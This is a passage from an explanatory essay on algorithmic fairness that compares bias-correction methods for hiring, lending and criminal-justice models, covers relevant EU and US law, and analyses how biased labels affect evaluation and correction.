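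They also took the recorded labels as true, although biased labels can hide unfairness, as happened with the hiring model. Biased labels can also distort estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that when policing is biased, a model that predicts rearrest less accurately does not necessarily predict crime less accurately.

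### Tests since then

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, found that no method consistently worked best. They applied seven methods, including group thresholds, to 44 datasets with various choices of group, training 5,440 models. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one dataset to another, and many of the methods hardly changed the results. How well they worked depended partly on how easily a model could predict a person's group from their other features.

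Simson and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt's, because the two experiments tested different things. Simson and colleagues used logistic regression, a fairly simple model, as the basis for both preprocessing and thresholds. In all five of Cruz and Hardt's main tasks, the best scores came from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On the income task, no version of logistic regression came near the best results, and thresholds can't make up for poor scores. A developer who has to use a simple model should therefore give more weight to Simson and colleagues' results, and one who can choose the model should first look for the most accurate one.

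In Narla's experiments, adjusting thresholds did not always make selection rates more equal. He used the threshold tool in Fairlearn, a popular free software package, to try to equalize selection rates in data on subjects such as reoffending, income, lending and health. The tool reduced the gap in only 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5.

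Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. Narla measured the gap in selection rates between the most- and least-selected groups, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Changing the decision about that one person moves the group's selection rate from 0% to 100%. The table shows the gaps for two kinds of model, in percentage points, before and after the tool set the thresholds.

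| Data and model | All groups | Groups of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7 → 57.1 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

Without the tiny groups, thresholds reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. A handful of test records is too few to judge how a model treats the people in those groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) likewise finds that, for small groups, standard measures often report gaps that are essentially noise, and it recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

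The remaining failure came from choosing thresholds on the model's training data. A random forest, another model made of decision trees, can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores for them are misleadingly good. On data about students' grades, thresholds chosen this way widened a gap between the sexes from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose them on records kept out of training, as Cruz and Hardt did, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

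A correction can also narrow the gap between groups while making the system worse. One model of loans from Lending Club, an online lender, predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Thresholds made the two rates almost equal, but they also raised the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The fairness correction wasn't the only cause of this increase, because Narla had also told the tool to give equal importance to accuracy on defaulters and on everyone else. A lender that checked only the ratio would have thought the correction had worked, even as it turned away many more good borrowers.

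### What developers use

Thresholds don't seem to be developers' usual choice. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 public GitHub projects that used fairness software. About 71% were tutorials or other exercises. Among the 60 projects with a practical purpose, inprocessing accounted for 44.8% of the corrections, preprocessing for 37.9% and postprocessing for 17.2%. Projects on credit approval used all three.

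These figures come from a small number of projects, and the systems that banks and employers run are rarely on GitHub. The figures also show which methods people chose, which may have little to do with which methods work. Das and colleagues found that users struggled to decide what fairness meant in their own case and often asked which method to use. Defrance and colleagues report that the documentation is often incomplete or too technical, and that researchers tend to compare new methods with a few old ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

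In surveys of research, the most common type of correction varies by field. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 software engineering studies and found that they concentrated on postprocessing, with little involvement from industry. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) covers methods that aim for fairness between groups while also treating similar individuals alike, and 60% of those methods were inprocessing. Setting separate thresholds for each group suits that aim poorly, because two people with the same score can get different decisions if they belong to different groups.

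### What the law asks for

The law can override the choice of method, and the European Union's AI Act puts much of its emphasis on data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. In exceptional cases, providers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

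A provider can't meet Article 10 by adjusting thresholds alone, because the duty applies to the data. But a provider that only meets Article 10 could still have a large gap in its outputs, because good data don't guarantee a fair model, as the reweighed exam scores showed.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on the outputs of automated hiring tools. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-average scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes the results. The law doesn't require anyone to examine the training data, and it sets no minimum ratio between groups. For the imaginary hiring model that selected 56% of men and 38% of women, an auditor would report a ratio of 0.68 for women, although the model satisfied equalised odds on its recorded labels.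 Under this law, the employer could publish that ratio and keep using the model.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hiring models probably count as such tests. If so, employers may not use the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Federal law also forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex, and outside mortgages they generally may not ask for an applicant's race.

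Saini and colleagues' ten firefighters come from the data behind Ricci v. DeStefano, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable to the minority candidates. Employers can therefore face legal trouble both for leaving a gap between groups alone and for closing it in the wrong way.

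Reweighing and exponentiated gradient avoid separate cutoffs, since the finished model can apply the same rule to every applicant. But both use race or sex to shape that rule, and it's much less clear whether American law allows this. An employer may face less legal risk if it looks for a better model before using any. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research showing that there are almost always several models that predict an outcome equally well. An employer could train 50 versions with different settings, as Cruz and Hardt did for each method, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups from among the most accurate.

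## Where should one intervene when the labels themselves are biased?

If the recorded labels are wrong, testing against them can make a fairer model look worse. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, each group had 500 qualified people, and raters passed 90% of them in group A and 60% in group B. An employer with 500 places could fill them all with qualified people from A, as the model's ranking recommends, or take 250 qualified people from each group. Everyone on either list can do the job. But 450 people on the all-A list have a positive label, compared with 225 + 150 = 375 on the mixed list, so the all-A list appears to be 90% correct and the mixed list only 75%.

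Most comparisons of fairness methods treat the recorded labels as true, according to *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026). Cruz and Hardt did too, so their ranking of methods may not hold where the labels are biased. To find out which methods work on biased labels, researchers need cases in which they know the truth. They have used mathematical proofs, a dataset with two sets of labels for the same people, and good data to which they deliberately added errors.

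### Correcting the applicants' scores

More records from the same raters would leave the qualified applicants' scores at 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. Reweighing narrows this gap but does not close it. It weights each positive label by 0.83 in A and 1.25 in B, so that the positive labels add up to 375 in both groups, and each negative label by 1.14 in A and 0.89 in B. Qualified applicants then score 375/(375 + 57) = 0.87 in A and 375/(375 + 179) = 0.68 in B, so an employer who fills 500 places by rank would still take nobody from B.

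A gap remains because the formula gives the same weight to all 700 of B's negative labels, though 200 belong to qualified people and 500 to unqualified ones. Reweighing can still be enough if the employer accepts everyone who scores above 0.5. If the raters had passed only 40% of the qualified people in B, reweighing would raise those people's score from 0.40 to 0.56, and the employer would accept them all.

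Choosing 250 people from each group works here because the groups are equally qualified. If B had only 200 qualified people, the same rule would admit 50 unqualified people from B and turn away 250 qualified people from A.

The employer can't tell from the labels alone which situation this is. Among 500 people in B who look the same to the model, 60% have a positive label. The raters may have overlooked the other 40%, or they may have noticed real weaknesses that the data don't record. If the raters were right about everyone in both groups, taking 250 people from each group would yield about 375 good employees, while taking all 500 from A would yield about 450.

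### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that requiring equal true positive rates can sometimes undo the bias, even when training uses only the biased labels. They assume that the best rule learnable from the features accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about a random share η of each. The records from group A are unbiased. In group B, only a share β₊ of the truly positive records and a share β₋ of the truly negative ones reach the dataset, and raters mislabel a share ν of the surviving positives as negative. These losses and errors are also random.

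If B makes up a share r of the population, the constraint recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best rule makes fewer errors on the biased data than rejecting everyone would, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. Both conditions hold at any severity of bias if B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter.

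Suppose group A has 750 people and group B has 250. The best rule accepts half of each group and misclassifies 20% of people. Raters mislabel 60% of the positives in B, and no records are missing. The table shows how many errors each rule makes.

| Rule | Errors by the recorded labels | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for A, reject everyone in B | 200 | 275 |
| Best rule for both groups | 245 | 200 |
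| Reject everyone in both groups | 425 | 500 |

Ordinary training would produce a rule that rejects everyone in B, because that gives the fewest recorded errors. The constraint prevents this, since a rule with a true positive rate of zero in B would also have to reject every positive in A, which would add far too many recorded errors. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it accepts 80% of the recorded positives in each group, 300 of 375 in A and 40 of 50 in B. Random mislabelling leaves fewer recorded positives in B but doesn't change the share of them that the rule accepts.

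Equalised odds, which seems to be a stricter version of the same requirement, would fail here. Because the mislabelled people count as negatives, the best rule appears to have a false positive rate of 42.5% in B and 20% in A, so equalised odds rules it out. Blum and Stangl also consider equal selection rates inadequate, but their counterexample involves missing records. In the example above, the best rule selects half of each group, so requiring equal selection rates would recover it too.

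Reweighting can correct either missing records or wrong labels, but it can fail when both occur. Suppose group B has 200 positives and 600 negatives, the dataset loses 400 of the negatives, and raters mislabel 100 of the positives. The remaining 400 records are 25% positive, which matches the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the qualified people in B have the wrong label.

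Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a more general explanation of why recovery is possible. If a person in B has a true chance q of being positive, the chance in the biased data is

(1 − ν)q / [(1 − c)q + c], where c = β₋/β₊.

This rises whenever q rises, so the bias lowers the scores in B without changing their order. In the example, true chances of 80% and 20% become 32% and 8%, and a threshold between 8% and 32% restores the right decisions. Sharma and Deshpande show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extend the result to cases where the best rule's error rate varies from person to person, and to models that may decline to decide a small share of cases. They also derive conditions under which equal selection rates work.

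The same idea improves on the employer's quota. If only 200 people in B are qualified and the raters pass 60% of them, B has 120 positive labels. Equalizing true positive rates on the recorded labels would give A 357 places and B 143, in proportion to the number of qualified people in each, and everyone selected would be qualified.

But this works only if the raters overlook people at random within each group. Suppose that B again has 500 qualified people, half of whom have taken a career break, and the raters pass everyone without a break but only 20% of those with one. They still pass 60% overall. The most accurate list that satisfies the constraint gives B only about 188 places, none of them to people who have taken a break. Real prejudice is probably more like this than like random mislabelling.

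### Real results and people's guesses

Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, presents a dataset, first published with Toon Calders, that contains both labels reflecting real people's prejudices and the true outcomes. It starts from records of secondary school students and their exam results. Each participant saw profiles of eight students, with details such as sex, study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked the students and guessed their grades. Some participants first saw information suggesting that boys do worse at school. The table compares the resulting pass-or-fail labels with the real results.

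| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Really passed | 361 | 346 |
| Really passed, but labelled as failing | 54 (15%) | 105 (30%) |
| Really failed | 67 | 82 |
| Really failed, but labelled as passing | 17 (25%) | 7 (9%) |

The participants underrated boys and overrated girls, but their errors were not random. Among the 191 heaviest drinkers, they wrongly failed a slightly larger share of girls than of boys. Most heavy drinkers were boys, however, so a stereotype about drinking harmed more boys than girls.

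Lenders trained models on the guesses and tested them on the real results. Two corrections, massaging and exponentiated gradient, reduced the gap in predicted pass rates but made the models less accurate about who had really passed, which Lenders calls "window dressing". Massaging changes the labels of borderline cases until the groups have equal pass rates, and exponentiated gradient was set to equalise selection rates. Both methods would have looked effective if they had been tested on the guesses, as in an ordinary comparison.

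A method can equalise pass rates without correcting any errors. The participants passed 324 girls and 248 boys, so equal rates would require another 76 boys to pass. The rates would be equal whether all 76 came from the 105 boys whom the participants had wrongly failed or 75 of them had really failed.

Situation testing did better. It compares each student's label with the labels of similar boys and similar girls to find labels that the student's sex seems to have affected. With logistic regression, it brought the predictions satisfactorily close to the truth, but its success depended a lot on the type of model. A fourth method, meta-fair learning, had acceptable accuracy but left a large gap between boys and girls.

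The dataset covers one school subject and only 856 students, which is too narrow a basis for ranking the methods for hiring or lending. Exam results can also reflect unequal opportunities, such as access to private tutoring, and the dataset can't show whether a method corrects for those. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) includes the dataset in a benchmark of ten methods, but notes that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small.

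### Adding known errors to good data

Researchers can get larger samples by adding the errors themselves. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) followed Blum and Stangl's model to remove or mislabel training records in 110 ways, and left the test data unchanged. Many fairness methods became much less fair and less accurate as the bias grew, but reweighing and exponentiated gradient stayed stable. The result for exponentiated gradient doesn't contradict its poor result on the students' data, because here the errors were random and the method aimed at equalised odds rather than equal selection rates. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the correct data often beat most of the fairness methods trained on biased data, which is a good argument for correcting the labels where possible.

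In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of wrong labels and missing records in five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In a dataset for predicting income, the true positive rate was 8 points higher for men than for women. Changing 20% of the women's positive labels to negative widened the gap to 21 points, as did removing every woman from the training data. For chest X-rays, the gap rose from 1 point to 9 with the changed labels, but only to 6 with all women removed. In most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group made little difference.

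Adding a group's badly labelled records can therefore harm the group more than leaving them out. With 20% of the positive labels changed, leaving out the group's records gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences could be chance. But leaving a group out is risky if it needs a different rule from everyone else. For instance, if women's heart attacks produced different symptoms from men's, a model trained only on men couldn't learn them.

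Wrong labels did less damage when the other features revealed little about a person's group, because the model then couldn't apply the raters' prejudice to one group alone. Similarly, it scored all the qualified applicants at 0.75 when it couldn't distinguish A from B. Removing features that reveal the group can help for the same reason, but it may also remove useful information.

Legast and colleagues tested eight corrections against both wrong labels and biased samples. They chose student datasets in which men and women had nearly equal success rates, treated the original results as true, and made men the disadvantaged group. In one kind of biased sample, weaker men were less likely to appear. In another, they removed successful men and unsuccessful women. The table summarises five of the corrections, judged on the original data.

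| Method | Wrong labels | Biased samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but could lose accuracy when bias was severe | Worked very well |
| Massaging | Helped moderately | Often created or increased unfairness against women |
| Leaving out sex | Usually worked well, but lost accuracy when most people had biased labels | Worked well |
| Changing uncertain decisions to equalise selection rates | Worked best when bias was moderate or severe | Often did harm |
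| Adjusting outputs to satisfy equalised odds | Often failed, because it used the wrong labels | Mixed results |

The method that worked best against wrong labels scored poorly when the researchers tested it on those same labels. Massaging scored well on them but greatly reduced true accuracy in the dataset where men were 82% of the students. Several methods improved both fairness and accuracy when judged on the original data, but the researchers had chosen data in which a fair model and an accurate one would make almost the same decisions. Leaving out sex worked well partly for the same reason.

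An employer can't use this table without knowing which kind of bias the data contain. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that label bias may be present when a model separates positive from negative labels less well in the disadvantaged group. In the example of the rated applicants, the model ranks a person with a positive label above one with a negative label 95% of the time in A and 86% in B, counting ties as half. But the figures would be the same if the raters had been right and the features were less informative about people in B. To decide between these explanations, the employer needs new information about the applicants.

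### Measuring something better

Suresh and Guttag's division of bias by stage suggests what data to collect. If an organisation chose the wrong proxy, it needs a different outcome to predict. If the proxy is reasonable but people recorded it unfairly, the organisation needs better labels. If it lacks outcomes for people who were rejected, it has to obtain some of those outcomes.

A better proxy can remove a bias that no adjustment to the old proxy would reveal, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced health costs with chronic conditions. But if the organisation has never collected the new outcome, recording it may take years. The new label may also serve a different goal, since choosing the sickest patients isn't the best way to save money.

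Checking a sample of labels is often cheaper. The employer could take 100 people with negative labels from each group and give them a thorough work test. On average, 9 from A and 29 from B would be qualified. The employer could then estimate that B has 300 + 0.29 × 700, or about 500, qualified people, with a margin of error of about 60. Dividing each group's scores by its estimated pass rate, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, would bring the scores of qualified people in both groups to about 1.

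If a work test takes half a day, testing 200 applicants would take 100 working days, and testing all 2,000 would take 1,000 days. The smaller check works only if the test is fair and the raters' mistakes were random within each group. If the raters mostly overlooked people with career breaks, the employer would need to test enough of those people to estimate a separate pass rate for them. An audit by people who share the raters' prejudice would miss its effects.

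An organisation with few reliable labels must also decide whether to use them for training or testing. Ceccon and colleagues suggest keeping good data about disadvantaged groups for testing. Legast and colleagues found that this could work even with biased samples, provided the data on the other group were good and the same rule suited both groups. Without some reliable labels for testing, the organisation couldn't tell whether any of its corrections had brought the model closer to the truth.

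Outcomes for rejected people cost the most to collect. Suppose a lender approved 100 randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. If 40 of them defaulted and each default cost $3,000, the lender would lose $120,000, less the interest from the other 60. With 50 people from each of two groups, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points in default rates could easily be due to chance. The borrowers who defaulted would also be left with debts and damaged credit records. In policing, random searches may be unacceptable whatever they cost. Courts can get some of this information about defendants without releasing them at random, by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, as the New York bail study did.

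Random selection also does not correct unfair measurement afterward. If an employer hires some applicants by lottery and a prejudiced manager then rates their work, the new data will cover people the employer used to reject, but their ratings will still be biased.
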